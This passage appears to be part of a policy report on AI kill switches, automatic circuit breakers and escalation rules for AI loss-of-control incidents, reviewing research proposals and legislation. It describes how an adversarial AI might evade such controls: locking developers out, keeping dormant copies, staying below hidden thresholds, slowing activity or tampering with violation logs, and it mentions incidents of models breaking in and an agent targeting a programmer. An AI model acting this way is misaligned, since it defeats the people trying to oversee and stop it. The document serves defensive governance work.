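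### Finding the right switch

A shutdown order is useful only if it reaches someone who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts possible switches by level, from the chips and buildings an AI system runs on to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control and may not be the developer. Action at every level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can cut power to one chip or to the whole building.

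The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can close the account. If an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping it may take several broad measures at once, which would require more coordination and cause more disruption. Whoever issues the order has to work out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

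The AI Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary only part of this range, because the Secretary can issue orders only to companies that meet the Act's definition. A cloud company that sells access to large models might qualify, but a network operator or a website under attack usually would not. Two outsiders, Hugging Face and PyPI, ended attacks in 2026 without needing an order. Both had to notice the problem themselves, and an official who wanted to warn them would first have had to know whom to contact.

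The limit matters more if a developer loses control of a model. Once someone has copied the weights to another computer, switching off the developer's own servers doesn't stop the copy. The same is true of models that companies publish for anyone to download. The Act requires the Secretary to consider how companies make their weights available when updating its definitions, but a new definition can't give a developer control over copies on other people's computers.

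The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) imagines a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. An order to the developer would achieve nothing by itself, because the developer would be locked out. Somebody would have to cut the power or the network, and only an official who knew which data centre to call could arrange that in time.

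The headline's stronger claim, that a kill switch would cause the catastrophe, is less convincing as a general rule, though a switch can do harm. An attacker might take control of it, and a sudden shutdown could be dangerous if air traffic controllers had come to depend on the model. The Act asks the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of backups. But a backup has to exist before the shutdown order arrives, and the Act lets the Secretary decide whether to require one.

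## Proposed automatic triggers for AI and the first test of escalation rules

The bills in Congress would let an official stop an AI model, but none sets a threshold at which a model would stop automatically. Researchers have proposed such triggers, mostly borrowing from stock exchanges and nuclear plants. Their proposals are more detailed about what should happen after a trigger fires than about what should fire it.

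### Breakers for accidents, escalation for adversaries

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides catastrophic loss of control into accidental and adversarial cases. In an accidental case, no AI system is trying to escape control. For example, many agents might interact so fast that they drain an energy supply or a financial market before anyone can step in. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to control it. Gruetzemacher would use circuit breakers for accidental cases. In adversarial cases, officials would escalate in steps, authorising more severe measures at each one.

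Accidents of this sort depend on systems reacting to one another, so cutting the connections between them should end the incident. Operators can then find the fault and reconnect the systems. An adversary would still be there after reconnection, and it could adapt to whatever officials had tried. Each measure against it therefore has to stay in place until someone has verified that the system is contained. The division also has a political reason. Companies and regulators could install breakers now with fairly little political opposition, because similar safeguards already exist elsewhere, but preparing to shut down networks or power stations requires the kind of authority that governments reserve for national security.

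Gruetzemacher sorts the responses into three classes by how much they disrupt:

| Class | Extent | Breakers for accidents | Escalation against adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating chosen systems, using other AI systems against the adversary |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, controls on computing power | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, an international response |
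| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders | Shutting down power and production |

Some of these "breakers" are not automatic triggers, since a regulator would have to order the shutdown.

The scheme works only if someone knows which kind of incident is under way, but Gruetzemacher sets detection and verification aside, which leaves a large gap. Anthropic changed its view of its own models' break-ins between July and September 2026. Those incidents were far smaller than the catastrophes Gruetzemacher has in mind, but they show how long it can take to judge a system's conduct. Gruetzemacher also describes a borderline case in which deeply embedded systems act together like an adversary although none has a hostile aim. It may be sensible to use Class 0 stops whatever the cause seems to be, and to investigate while the system is off.

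Breakers are also little use against slow capture, a kind of accident on Gruetzemacher's list in which a society comes to depend on AI over many years and people lose the skills to manage without it. The change is too gradual to produce a sudden jump in any reading that would trip a breaker.

After a halt, Gruetzemacher wants systems to restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis and stay there until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Lifting the restrictions too early would let the threat resume. After an accident, switching off the mechanism the agents used to coordinate may be enough to remove the threat, but an adversarial system might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines.

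### Why the largest shutdowns should not be automatic

Class 2 measures would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher warns that circuit breakers are generally a poor fit for this class because a false activation would do so much harm. These measures would need approval at the highest political level and verification to an extremely high degree of confidence.

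An invented example shows how reliable an automatic trigger would have to be. Suppose a real emergency of this class has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year, and the trigger always catches it. If the trigger also fires falsely once a century on average, it will cause ten false shutdowns for every justified one. To make the two equally common, engineers would have to cut false activations to one every 1,000 years. They could not confirm that rate by waiting, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a false activation.

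Gruetzemacher allows an exception for breakers with extreme thresholds, which might be useful if a loss of control has already damaged people's ability to contain it. A protocol might require operators of essential infrastructure to shut it down without further orders if officials can't reach them. This resembles Perimeter, the Soviet system that passed launch authority to a bunker crew, and it has a similar weakness. A solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack could also cut communications, and isolated operators would struggle to distinguish either from a loss of control.

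The scheme's fail-safe rule, under which a faulty breaker disconnects the system, also fits poorly here. The rule suits a reactor or a single data centre, which is usually safer off. But if a faulty breaker disconnected a national power grid, the fault would itself cause a disaster, and anyone who wanted a blackout would have a reason to damage the breaker.

### Breakers for markets of AI agents

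In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied circuit breakers to AI agents that trade with one another. They think human-level general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents that share work and buy each other's services, rather than in a single model. Such a network might form without anyone designing it, in which case nobody would have tested it as a whole. They propose keeping the agents in a closed market, with controlled links to the outside world and a verified owner for every agent.

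The breakers would respond to volatility and other measures of risk to the whole market, including:

- a rapid rise in how often agents trade with each other
- one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources
- the rate at which agents create new tools

A separate set of controls would respond to signs of a sudden gain in ability, such as an agent creating many new agents or a jump in success on benchmark tasks.

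The mildest response would raise transaction costs or limit how many requests certain fast-moving agents could make. The most severe would pause all non-essential agent activity. If the agents seemed to be gaining ability too quickly, the system could quarantine them and cap their resources. In an emergency, it could also disable high-risk functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

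A halt would begin automatically and send the anomaly for analysis, but ending it would require judgment, because full activity would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The proposal sets no time limit, whereas a Level 1 or Level 2 halt on the US stock market ends after 15 minutes whatever caused the fall. An anomaly that nobody could explain might keep an agent market closed for weeks, and operators who were losing money would have a strong reason to classify it as harmless.

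Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend hidden triggers that change over time. Hiding the threshold should also weaken the magnet effect, because nobody would know when a halt was near. But secrecy prevents owners from planning around the rule and outsiders from checking whether the operator applied it fairly. An operator who can quietly move the threshold also has the discretion that Kydland and Prescott wanted to take away from policymakers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the kinds of behaviour that count and the possible responses, keep the exact numbers secret, and have an independent auditor check each halt afterwards.

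Whoever runs the breakers would have great power over the market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or even the network of agents, could take control of this central system and disable it or use it as a weapon.

The design also assumes that one operator can see and halt everything. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), shows that this assumption may rarely hold. One organisation can stop every agent only if it governs them all. If several organisations share a platform, they have to agree in advance on who may halt whose agents. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, so nobody may be able to halt them all.

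### Ten incidents, three outcomes

The first attempt to run escalation rules on documented AI incidents seems to be that of Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. Their framework, first published in April, is for deciding when an incident needs an international response, not when to switch off a model. An assessor works through eight criteria:

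1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is the AI system in scope? The framework itself excludes no field, including military use.
3. Has the incident met a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a broader pattern, so that the assessor should add several incidents together?
5. Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing its spread across borders require international coordination?
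7. Will irreversible harm have consequences in other countries that require coordination?
8. Does a near miss reveal a danger that others may not have dealt with?

Meeting criterion 3, 5, 6 or 7 leads to escalation. Meeting only the last leads to an alert, which shares information or offers help. The assessor discards everything else. The ten incidents came out as follows:

| Incident | Outcome |
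|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Thousands of users create sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Psychological harm linked to conversations with chatbots | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funds influence campaigns that use AI | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
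| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot in India, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israeli forces reportedly use AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a user who later attacks a school | Discard |

The five escalations, two alerts and three discards can't be read as a success rate, because Gomez and colleagues wrote the framework, chose the incidents and applied the rules themselves, with no independent answer to compare against. It was also a desk exercise, with no emergency under way. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently. They used the Israeli case to test a military exclusion, although their framework doesn't have one. They escalated the deepfake and chatbot cases at the severity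 criterion, although neither had reached level 4 in any single category. An official with only the written rules might have decided these cases differently.

The exercise is more useful for finding faults in existing rules. Gomez and colleagues identify four designs that can lead to missed activations:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer can see that someone has stolen a model but usually can't see what the thief does with it.
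- **Judging each incident alone.** The Grok users acted separately, and the harm came from their combined output of about 6,700 images an hour at its peak. The framework groups incidents that share a cause and fall within 30 to 90 days of each other, depending on the kind of cause.
- **Using legal terms that officials can't test quickly.** The EU's AI Act counts some breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, which a lawyer could spend weeks assessing. Regulators could choose measurable substitutes beforehand.
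- **Treating a continuing harm as a single event.** A rule that looks for a moment of onset doesn't fit a problem that is present every week.

Grouping incidents requires data from several companies, and sometimes even that isn't enough. The Russian influence campaigns left no signal in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found them.

### Acting before harm, and harm that never stops

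A pre-harm trigger starts a response after a dangerous event, even if nobody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues propose three such events. The first is an AI system giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is the theft of a model that could greatly help criminals, if nobody has confirmed that the model is contained. The third is a developer being unable to confirm that it can correct a system or shut it down. As a precedent, they cite WHO's list of diseases for which a single case requires notification.

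The trigger for lost control is harder for developers to avoid because it puts the burden of proof on them. In September 2026 it would arguably have applied to OpenAI from when its automatic shutdown failed until staff stopped the run by hand. But even a trigger designed to act before harm occurs can't fire until somebody notices the event, and slow detection was the main delay in most of the incidents disclosed in 2026.

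Gomez and colleagues also want assessors to start from the worst plausible estimate of permanent damage. They measure it with a number, D, from 0 (everything is recoverable) to 1 (nothing is). The assessor estimates D separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control, restoring the technical system and repairing the effects on society. If the developer can't regain control, D is automatically 1 for the last two as well. Assessors can lower their estimates later. This approach draws on the idea in environmental economics that, when damage may be permanent, it is worth keeping options open until better information arrives. This approach should reduce missed activations but increase false ones.

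Continuing harms need a different kind of trigger, because a steady number stays on one side of a fixed threshold. OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the number stayed at that level, a trigger set at 100,000 users would fire every week, and officials would soon ignore it. A trigger set at a million would never fire, however badly those 500,000 people were affected.

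As a remedy, Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring changes from a normal level, such as a sudden spike or a sustained rise. Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that the first step is to define an acceptable baseline. A poorly chosen baseline can hide a steady rise. Suppose a trigger fires when weekly cases are 10% above their average for the previous four weeks. If cases grow by 1% a week, each week is only about 2.5% above that average, so the trigger never fires, even though cases double in about 70 weeks. A fixed baseline would catch the same rise in the tenth week. But the trigger would also have to count cases as a share of users, or a service could set it off just by becoming more popular.

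### Looking for AI's equivalent of a share index

An automatic trigger for AI needs a measure as quick and as hard to distort as the S&P 500. Candidates include agent traffic, access violations and spread across systems.

Agent traffic is the number of requests or transactions that agents make. The company running the agents can count it within seconds, as can a marketplace or cloud provider for its own part of the network, but nobody sees the total. Traffic is also only loosely related to danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked too slowly to stand out in ordinary traffic, while a harmless shopping rush could produce a huge spike. A company could keep its count down by changing what it counts as an agent. An attacker could flood a market with requests to set off the trigger and halt a competitor's business, and an AI system could slow down or pass work to other agents to stay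 below the threshold.

Access violations are attempts to use systems or data without permission. The agent's operator and the target's owner can each log a recognised violation almost immediately. Violations are more closely tied to harm than traffic is, and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) includes unauthorised acquisition of resources among seven warning signs of a loss of control. But a company can reduce its violations by giving its agents wider permissions, without changing their behaviour. An outsider could trigger a halt by tricking an agent into attempting something forbidden. An AI system with stolen credentials may appear to have permission, and one that can tamper with the logs may erase the record of its violations. Tests of hacking ability also produce violations by design.

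Spread means the number of separate systems or organisations that an incident has reached. It comes closest to measuring the emergency itself, but someone has to combine reports from many organisations, which can take days or months. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) describes a percolation threshold, the point at which a local failure can spread through much of a network of agents. In a simple version, let R be the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. If R is below 1, one compromised agent leads to an expected total, including itself, of

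1 / (1 − R).

That is two agents if R is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Above 1, the failure can keep growing until it runs out of agents to reach. An R of 1 therefore looks like a natural place for a trigger, but R would have to be estimated very accurately. If the estimate is 0.95, give or take 0.1, the failure might stop at about seven agents or spread through the whole network.

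Such an incident could also spread faster than anyone could count the agents affected. Gomez and colleagues cite research by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image could compromise up to a million AI agents. If the number affected doubled every minute, starting from one, it would pass 1,000 after ten minutes and a million after 20. A trigger set at 1,000 would leave ten minutes to act before the total reached a million, so a count that took 15 minutes to collect would arrive too late to stop much of the spread.

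Spread can also be manipulated. A company could report one incident as several unrelated ones, or avoid searching for other incidents. An attacker could leave false traces in many places to make a small incident look large. An AI system could keep copies inactive so that they produced no signal.

Supervisors could instead measure the conditions that make spread likely. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) offers several variables, each on a scale from 0 to 1, including how far agents respond to the same signals at the same speed, how much they depend on the same suppliers, and how well supervisors can reconstruct and interrupt their decisions. These conditions probably change too slowly to trigger a halt, but a regulator could use them to decide where to set tighter thresholds.

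Combining several readings would reduce false activations, as it does in a reactor. But all three could come largely from the developer's own logs, so one fault or intruder could distort them all. Reports from outside organisations, such as Hugging Face and PyPI, would be a more independent check.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead combine the warning signs into a scale from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (emergency). Its definitions rely on words such as "sporadic" and "widespread", so it is a guide to judgment rather than an automatic trigger. The Hugging Face break-in would be hard to place on the scale because it began in a test, which suggests Level 1, but harmed a real company and arguably showed several warning signs at once, which suggests Level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that by Level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use, with too little time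 left to contain it.

### Defined conditions and human decisions

Without a good index, governments can still define conditions in words and have a person decide what to do once they are met. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a July 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found "no clear thresholds" for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider making incident reporting mandatory.

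*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that when thresholds are vague, disagreement about whether one has been crossed can block action. Developers' published thresholds for dangerous abilities differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to check them. Governments therefore need to know beforehand who will act, and with what authority, expertise and resources.

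In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them, with no substitute for any. If a government had a 90% chance of having each capability ready, independently of the rest, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12 ready. The count of 12 is rough because they rated each capability at most twice, but it suggests that governments could waste a well-designed trigger by failing to prepare the response.

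The most developed proposal for combining automatic triggers with official judgment comes from the research institute Chatham House. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) recommends emergency powers that are "automatically activated" under predefined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict AI systems and contact other governments through prepared channels. Courts would limit these powers, and strict transparency rules would keep officials accountable to the public.

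In this design, a rule makes the powers available, and officials choose whether and how to use them. The powers are conditional, but nobody has to take the political risk of declaring an emergency first. That might have shortened WHO's delay over Ebola in 2014. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the Secretary would control both the availability of the powers and their use. Neither arrangement forces officials to act, so they could still fail to do so once the powers are available.

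False activations matter less for conditions of this kind than for a trigger that cuts off a service, because nothing stops until an official gives an order. The greater danger is a condition that is nearly always met. If a single agent disobeying an instruction were enough to meet it, officials could use the emergency powers all year. Wilkinson and colleagues leave the choice of conditions to governments. A government could reduce the danger by making each activation expire after a few days and requiring a court or legislature to approve any extension.
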